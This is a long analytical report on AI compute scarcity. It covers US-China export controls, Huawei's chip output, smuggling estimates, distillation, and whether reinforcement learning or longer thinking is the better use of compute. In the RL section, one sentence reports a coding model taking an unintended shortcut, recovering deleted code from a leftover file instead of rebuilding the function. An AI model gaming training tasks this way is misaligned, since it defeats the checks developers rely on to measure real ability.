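Start-ups and universities can't offer ten-year contracts worth billions, and Broadcom won't guarantee their loans, so they have to rent compute at market prices. When those prices rise 30%, a fixed budget buys 23% less compute.

CNAS wants Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power. Congress approved $30 million for 2026, while the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion, or about 23,000 times as much. At the March price, $30 million would rent about 680 B200 chips for a year.

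Subsidies at this scale would raise prices only slightly, even though they can't create more chips while supply is fixed. Ten times the current budget would still be less than 0.05% of the cloud companies' investment. A stronger objection is that the money wouldn't buy access to the most advanced research. It could pay for many small experiments but not for training a leading model, since matching what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone would take about 330 times the programme's annual budget.

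The tighter export limits that CNAS favours wouldn't necessarily help researchers, because the large AI companies could outbid them for the extra chips. For researchers to benefit, public funding would have to accompany the limits.

Independent safety researchers can do some of their work with modest computing power, such as studying small models with published weights. Testing agents is more expensive because each attempt can be very long. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi imply a price of about $12 per million output tokens, so 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each would cost $12,000 for a single model, and the leading companies' models may cost more. Whatever their compute budget, researchers also need the company's permission for some tests, including any that examine a closed model's internal workings. Companies could help by giving outside researchers free use of their models and deeper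 access to them.

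## How does scarcity shape competition between the United States and China?

The United States and its allies control the best AI chips and the machines that make them, while China builds power plants much faster. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, which have far less computing capacity than their American rivals. The Chinese companies make up some of the difference by building efficient models, using hardware rented abroad or smuggled in, and training on American models' output. Their best models have stayed within months of the leading American ones.

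### Chips on one side, electricity on the other

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate uses customs records and production data, so it counts chips by location. Servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia.

China has the advantage in electricity. Its generating capacity grew by roughly 430 gigawatts in 2024, while US capacity grew by about 50, according to official statistics. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, so China's lead in dependable power is smaller than those totals suggest. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly subsidise up to half the electricity costs of large data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*.

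Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), writing for Rhodium Group in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, similarly rate China ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Cheap electricity can partly make up for inefficient chips, but only if a company can get enough of them.

### What do the export controls block?

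The controls cover four things. Companies need a US licence to sell China the most advanced finished chips. Chinese chip designers can't freely buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment, including ASML's EUV machines. The newest rule covers remote use of chips that never enter China.

| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei, now China's leading AI chip designer |
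| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | Tightens and widens the chip rules |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Adds the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules; lifts this in July |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200 |
| 19 November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing capacity |

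China has also restricted chip imports. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, Beijing limited purchases of the chip. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

Before the November rule, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips abroad without breaking US law. In November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described one of China's leading developers trying to do so. The US government wants to stop companies from getting round its restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

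The rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

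$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758\ \text{H100s}.$$

A company with 758 H100s running at 35% of their rated speed could pre-train DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 in about 73 days. The threshold therefore allows some serious work but is far too low for training a leading model of 2026 or serving millions of users. Linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese, so the company can't get round the rule by renting through an office in Singapore.

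Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying American companies don't need licences for chips going to those five countries.

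In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia in 2026, by the estimate of Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Epoch AI's full report multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their average performance. Huawei is likely to make 1.5 million chips that each do 0.59 times the work of an H100, and Nvidia 5.9 million that each do 3.9 times the work of one. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is then

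$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.59}{5.9 \times 3.9} \approx 3.8\%.$$

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share reaches only 6%.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip count from the memory it could get:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
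| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Processors seem easier for Huawei to get than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process at least 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. Turning a wafer into a finished Huawei chip also takes about eight months, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

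Huawei has designed its chips around the memory shortage. The 950PR is for reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth, so the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes to the 950DT, which is for writing answers.

China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output would provide about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's, because Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply to fall to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as its processors improve. Nvidia would still be about 100 times ahead.

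Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wouldn't do much to close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia will probably make close to 100 million in 2028.

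Huawei is less far behind Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a reasoning model can generate text. With only Chinese HBM, it could supply 3.2% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028, compared with about 1% as much arithmetic. Huawei's next system also links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. However, distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections that may become congested.

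Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Other companies may have done better since. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

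Epoch AI's forecasts for 2028 and later could be far off because they depend on Chinese memory factories that have barely started producing HBM. The gap between the two countries is more certain for 2026. Feith, in a Hudson Institute piece, cites a separate estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States that year.

### What satellite images show

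Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

They first estimated the site's power from satellite images. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much computing equipment a building can hold. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Three were running, judging by water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured streaks in the images that suggested moving fans.

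Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range would be roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Another Epoch AI page, discussed earlier, gives Colossus 2 a higher capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5%.

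Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and Cottier and Bye could have missed some. But a site would have to be many times the size of Horinger to rival Colossus 2, and one that big would be hard to miss.

Horinger's chips also need roughly three times as much power as Colossus 2's for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing equipment in use at 170 megawatts, which works out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,200 to 1,600 at Colossus 2. The difference matters less in a region with plenty of cheap electricity.

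Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about 4% of the capacity planned for Meta's Hyperion site by then.

DeepSeek reportedly plans a much bigger cluster, a gigawatt-scale one built from Huawei's newest chips (Gerke, *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). Epoch AI's figures for Horinger's next building imply that a gigawatt would power about 560,000 of these chips, but Huawei will probably make only 320,000 in 2026 for all its customers. The finished cluster would have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. Colossus 2 already has at least four times as much and uses slightly less electricity.

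### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates. The first starts with court cases and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

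Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and smuggling that nobody has noticed. For example, if half of the 282,000 arrived and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be

$$\frac{282{,}000 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 564{,}000.$$

The full calculation gives a median of 530,000. Investigators find an unknown share of the smuggling, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

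The second estimate is based on sales inside China. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips, and Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by how much each one might sell, which gave a median of 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely on reporters and prosecutors, so they could miss some of the same chips.

Trade records provide more direct evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade records can disagree for innocent reasons.

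### How do Chinese companies cope?

The shortage has affected Chinese users. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026 because it couldn't meet demand for its Kimi K3 model, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In November, DeepSeek reportedly limited non-paying users' daily use and cut off their long conversations, as described in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). Long conversations are an obvious thing to limit because their caches take up a lot of memory.

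Chinese developers have also found methods that need less computing and memory, as in the design of Kimi K2.6 described earlier. American companies can use the same methods, so these methods help China most when American companies don't already have something similar.

A quicker way to save computing is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger one. The hardware-engineering agents described earlier learned this way from DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Distillation is also cheap. At $12 per million tokens, 100,000 answers as long as R1's on the physics questions described earlier would total about 1.5 billion tokens and cost about $18,000.

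Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chip controls alone can't stop this. A company can block suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1, but imitators can always learn something from a model that is useful to customers. Imitation alone rarely produces a model better than the original, so Chinese developers still need their own reinforcement learning to get ahead.

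It is hard to tell how much of any particular model's ability comes from distillation. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that Moonshot's K3 model came close to the leading American systems although the company had relatively little computing capacity. Moonshot also faces allegations that it extracted capabilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips to develop K3. If the allegations are true, K3 is weaker evidence that clever design can replace hardware.

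Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all the computing it rents overseas, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case. Under the November rule, Moonshot could still use overseas data centres that stay below the threshold or get a licence.

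Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This lets a company with few chips reach more users, because other companies can run the model on their own hardware. But the company also gives away a product it might have sold. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they have less money for chips even when they can find a seller.

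### Do the controls work?

Supporters of export controls can point to how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The US government decided to allow H200 sales partly because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei was falling further behind, and Epoch AI's later estimates support him. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad, so it isn't yet competing with Nvidia outside China either.

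The usage limits at DeepSeek and Moonshot are weaker evidence. American companies also limit their users, even though they can buy any chip they can afford. A lack of money may also explain some of the shortage in China.

Critics argue that export controls encourage China to replace American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls became stricter, and suggests that scarcity led to many of the efficient methods Chinese companies now publish. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero".

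The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the growth, because China has its own reasons for wanting a domestic chip industry and subsidises one. But a company that can't buy from Nvidia has little choice except to buy from Huawei, and its engineers then help improve Huawei's software.

Controls on finished chips give Huawei customers, while controls on memory and equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. For now, the limits on production matter more, since Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Letting Nvidia sell more chips to China would probably do little to reduce Huawei's sales in the next year or two, but it would add to China's total computing capacity. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made by March have about 28% of the computing capacity of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

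The balance could change around 2028 if Chinese factories can make much more memory. Huawei's growth might then depend more on how many customers it has, and the critics' argument would be stronger.

The controls have also reduced Nvidia's sales. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold no H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its revenue from data-centre computing was still 50% higher than a year earlier. China also caused part of the loss, because it restricts purchases of chips that the United States allows.

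While chips are scarce, a lost sale to China costs Nvidia little, since it can usually use the capacity to make chips for another customer. In October 2025 the company said it expected $500 billion in orders for its two newest generations of chips. Lost sales will cost more if supply catches up with demand, and more still if Chinese developers have become used to Huawei's software by then.

### What does the gap between models show?

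In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A few months later, Goujon and colleagues rated the two countries equal in models. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

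A seven-month gap is surprisingly small given how little hardware China has. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute, and the world's total has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it takes

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

to grow sevenfold. If the quality of models simply followed national computing capacity, China would be about two years behind.

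Efficient methods, distillation and overseas rental probably explain some of the difference. Followers also have an easier job, because they know which approaches worked and can skip many failed experiments. National totals matter less than what a single company can gather for its best model. The benchmark gap doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes, so it can't show how far behind China would be without access to American models, or how far ahead it would be without the controls.

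It also covers only released models. If American companies keep their strongest models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. Even if two companies have models that solve the same problems, the company with more chips can run more copies, let each one reason for longer and do more experiments for the next version.

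The gap also grows between releases. Suppose American models improve steadily and a Chinese company's new model is seven months behind at release. If the company releases a model every six months, it will be 13 months behind just before the next one, or 19 months if the interval doubles, as Moonshot fears. China as a whole would fall behind by less if other Chinese companies released models in between.

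## What do more training and longer thinking each buy?

More reinforcement learning (RL) and longer thinking both make a reasoning model more accurate, but each further gain of the same size usually takes several times as much computing as the one before. In OpenAI's first reasoning models, a tenfold increase in thinking improved accuracy about twice as much as a tenfold increase in RL. But a developer pays for training once and for thinking every time someone uses the model, so which is better value depends partly on how much people use it.

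### Why does each gain cost more?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that go into it, such as compute or data. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs, then use it to estimate what a large run would achieve before paying for it.

Charts of performance usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same amount. If the results form a straight line, then

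$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

where $C$ is compute and $b$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose $b$ is 15 and a $1 million run scores 30%. Reaching 45% then costs $10 million, 60% costs $100 million and 75% costs $1 billion. The line looks steady, but every step along it costs ten times as much as the last.

No score can exceed 100%, so the line has to bend eventually. Predictions far beyond the measured range depend heavily on where it does.

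### How predictable is reinforcement learning?

The largest early study, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 aside to test it. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the power laws common in pre-training:

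$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $R_C$ is the rate after using compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, $B$ was about 2. At that value, twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 80% of the possible gain and four times gives 94%, so the next doubling can add very little.

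They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This is good evidence that a stable run will keep following the formula, but the test covered only a doubling of compute. It is much weaker evidence for a developer planning a run 100 times larger.

Some choices raised the model's performance ceiling. Using more precise numbers in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved the final result. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other popular techniques mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A developer who compares methods only on short runs can therefore pick the wrong one.

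Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked more closely at model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 50,000 mathematics problems. Their formula predicts $L$, the share of test problems that a model with $N$ parameters gets wrong:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

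$E(N)$ reflects where the model starts, and $k(N)$ measures how quickly it learns. If $k$ were 0.1, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the error rate from 50% to 40%, and another tenfold increase would cut it to 32%. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters as $k(N)$ approached its limit, $K_{\max}$. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. Repeating a small set of good problems worked nearly as well as using new ones, which helps when graded problems are scarce.

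The two formulas differ for very large runs, with errors falling towards zero under one and performance levelling off at a ceiling under the other. Tan and colleagues' runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds or thousands of times less than DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning, so their results can't show which formula is right at that scale.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to test how a developer should divide an RL budget. They varied the number of problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates, which multiply to give the total number of attempts. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget up to 512, though they tried as many as 2,048. R1 used 16. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a success only 15% of the time, while 512 attempts almost always do.

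RL doesn't scale this neatly everywhere. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing systems at Google DeepMind and predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger. They had to replace the games' own scores, which were too erratic, with Elo ratings like those used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 Elo points, enough to beat a system trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. But in one game the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

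### Is longer thinking the better buy?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning (RL) needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME competition, 100 times more thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two.

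The exact number is a little lower. RL gained 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point gain would take

$$10^{60/16.5} \approx 4{,}300$$

times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart, which runs from o1 to its successor o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. That works out at about 7,400 for the same 60 points. Ord's figure is a reasonable rounding if the straight line holds.

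Ord also checks the rule against other models. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it, which fits the rule. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, which he says would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used to train GPT-5, so this comparison can't test the rule. Better base models and other improvements may also explain some of both gains.

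His most dramatic claim has much weaker support. He estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training, roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next, would take a millionfold increase in RL. He equates 100 times the pre-training with 1,000 times the thinking, and 1,000 times the thinking with a million times the RL. One of the two sources for the first conversion studied board games. The result is also very sensitive to the second conversion. If the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the thinking line instead of half as steep, the required increase in RL would fall to about 32,000-fold.

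Ord links the poor returns to how little information a grade contains. That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant handicap would raise the compute needed to reach every point without making the line flatter. The line flattens if the model learns less from each unit of compute as training goes on. This probably happens, because answers get longer during training but each still gets only one grade.

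### When does RL stop being cheap?

At first, increasing RL added little to total training compute because developers were using so little of it. Suppose RL starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The last column applies Ord's rule that using ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as thinking for three times as long.

| RL compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in total from the row above | Increase in thinking with the same benefit |
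|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold | 10-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold | 32-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

The first 100-fold increase in RL compute roughly doubles total training compute. The second multiplies the total by another 50 and raises the score by the same number of points as the first. In his October essay, Ord expected cheap scaling to end after one more tenfold increase. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a tenfold or 100-fold increase before that point.

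The table leaves out the cost of serving users. By the rough split given earlier, OpenAI spent about $5 of every $100 of compute in 2025 on final training runs and $50 on inference. If half of that $5 went on RL, ten times as much RL would cost another $22.50, while 3.2 times as much thinking would bring the same benefit for another $108. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost $225, so longer thinking would then be cheaper. On these numbers, RL is worth one more tenfold increase after it catches up with pre-training.

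That comparison favors RL by assuming that the better-trained model thinks no longer than before. Ord's central point is that RL helps mostly by teaching models to make use of longer thinking. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote about 30 times as many tokens as the model it probably came from, and most of its improvement came from the extra length. But the comparison also puts RL at a disadvantage, since many users ask easy questions and wouldn't need three times as much thinking.

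Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that longer thinking is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve. But it points out that RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of thinking, so no exchange rate between training and thinking applies to those tasks.

Epoch AI also doubts that the slope of the RL line is fixed. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as the standard one. If OpenAI's line became twice as steep, multiplying RL compute would bring the same gain as multiplying thinking compute by the same factor, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so their experiments show only how much the method can matter.

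The cost of thinking is falling too. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years, but that doesn't help a company that needs the best available result now. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar work.

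Ord's rule describes the results of OpenAI's early reasoning models on one competition fairly well. The evidence is too thin for using it to forecast how much compute RL will need with later methods.

### Did RL catch up with pre-training?

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that RL compute might reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At those rates, if RL compute started at a hundredth of the total, it would catch up in about ten months. After that it could grow only as fast as total compute, and progress in reasoning might slow.

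The first part came true quickly for at least one leading developer. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the model had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel attributed major recent gains to the growth in RL compute.

Cursor, a smaller developer that makes a coding tool, went further. It used 20 times as much RL on its second model as on its first, starting from the same base. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the training after pre-training took more compute than pre-training itself.

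Whether RL has caught up with pre-training depends on whether both are measured in dollars or in FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their rated speed during RL and 15% to 35% during pre-training. With values from the middle of those ranges, the same number of operations costs twice as much in RL, so RL catches up in dollars well before it does in FLOP.

Evidence of the predicted slowdown is harder to find. Cursor reported that its model kept improving as RL compute grew, although it used its own benchmark and was promoting its own product. Across the industry, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which suggests that progress had not stalled. These results don't refute the forecast, because You had said that progress might continue through better data and methods even if compute grew more slowly. Companies also publish too little to show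 whether growth in RL compute slowed.

Developers can run out of hard tasks before they run out of compute. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5, the model began to solve most of its practice problems, so the company had to find and create harder ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. Some of these tasks had unintended shortcuts. In one, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted function but instead recovered part of the code from a leftover file.

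### Three ways to spend more on an answer

A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, make several attempts at the same problem, or divide the work among several agents.

In a single chain of reasoning, each step can build on the ones before it, and the model can notice a mistake and go back. Ord finds it fairly typical for scores on reasoning benchmarks to rise from 20% to 80% when the model uses 100 times as many tokens, though some combinations of model and task level off sooner. When a chain outgrows the model's memory, the model can write a summary and continue from that. Cursor includes these summaries in training, so a summary that loses important information tends to lead to a lower reward.

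Making several attempts takes no extra skill from the model, but something has to choose between the answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured this on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL:

| Method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Tokens per problem after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 19% | 6,500 |
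| 16 attempts, most common answer | 17% | 26% | 104,000 |
| 16 attempts, perfect choice | 30% | 40% | 104,000 |
| 256 attempts, perfect choice | 62% | 61% | 1.7 million |

"Perfect choice" means that a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. Using 16 times as many tokens raises the trained model's score by about 7 points with a simple vote and 21 with perfect choice. A program that runs tests or verifies a proof can come close to perfect choice, but no such checker exists for a legal memo.

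Repeated attempts also help less than one might expect. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the trained model solves 40% of them. It would solve 97% if it had a 19% chance on every problem, but it gets some right almost every time and others almost never, so most of the extra attempts make no difference.

Parallel agents mainly save time. Suppose a programming job has ten separate parts of 100,000 tokens each. At 32 tokens per second, one agent would take almost nine hours, while ten agents would take 52 minutes. At $12 per million tokens, the output costs $12 either way, though the ten agents also have to read the same background material and combine their work. If each part has a 95% chance of being right, the whole job has only a 60% chance. Catching every failed part and retrying it once would raise that to about 98%, for roughly 5% more output plus the cost of checking. As with repeated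 attempts, the benefit depends on a good checker.

### When does longer thinking hurt?

Longer answers don't help if the model does nothing useful with the extra length. Trained reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking a step, so Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to do the same at fixed points. Its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. In another version, all 282 answers with six or more forced pauses were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer on average. Where the model stops to check seems to matter, and a fixed rule can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

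This was a small model without reasoning training, and a trained one may do better when told to continue. But good models also waste tokens, as R1 does on easy questions, and developers now train against this. Cursor subtracts a penalty for length that rises steeply at first and then more gently, so it penalizes needless effort relatively more on a simple request than on a job with hundreds of steps. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Sonnet 3.7, according to Epoch AI.

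### Does RL teach anything new?

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They tested models before and after RL, giving them many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The models with RL solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but with enough attempts the models without RL caught up or overtook them.

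Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. In the table above, RL nearly doubles accuracy on the first attempt, but the advantage is gone by 256 attempts. RL also made the answers less varied. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the model had almost 16 different openings before RL and about three after it.

However, scoring by final answers probably overstates the untrained model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. The untrained model's answers are more varied, which makes it more likely to get one right by luck.

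If RL only made the model favour answers it already considered likely, a sampling method that does this directly should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues tried such a method, which recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL on an easier benchmark, depending on the model, and brought no consistent improvement on AIME. They then let the model from before RL write the answer, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only 4% of the tokens but recovered 90% of the gain. Most of the substitutions they examined were ordinary changes of wording.

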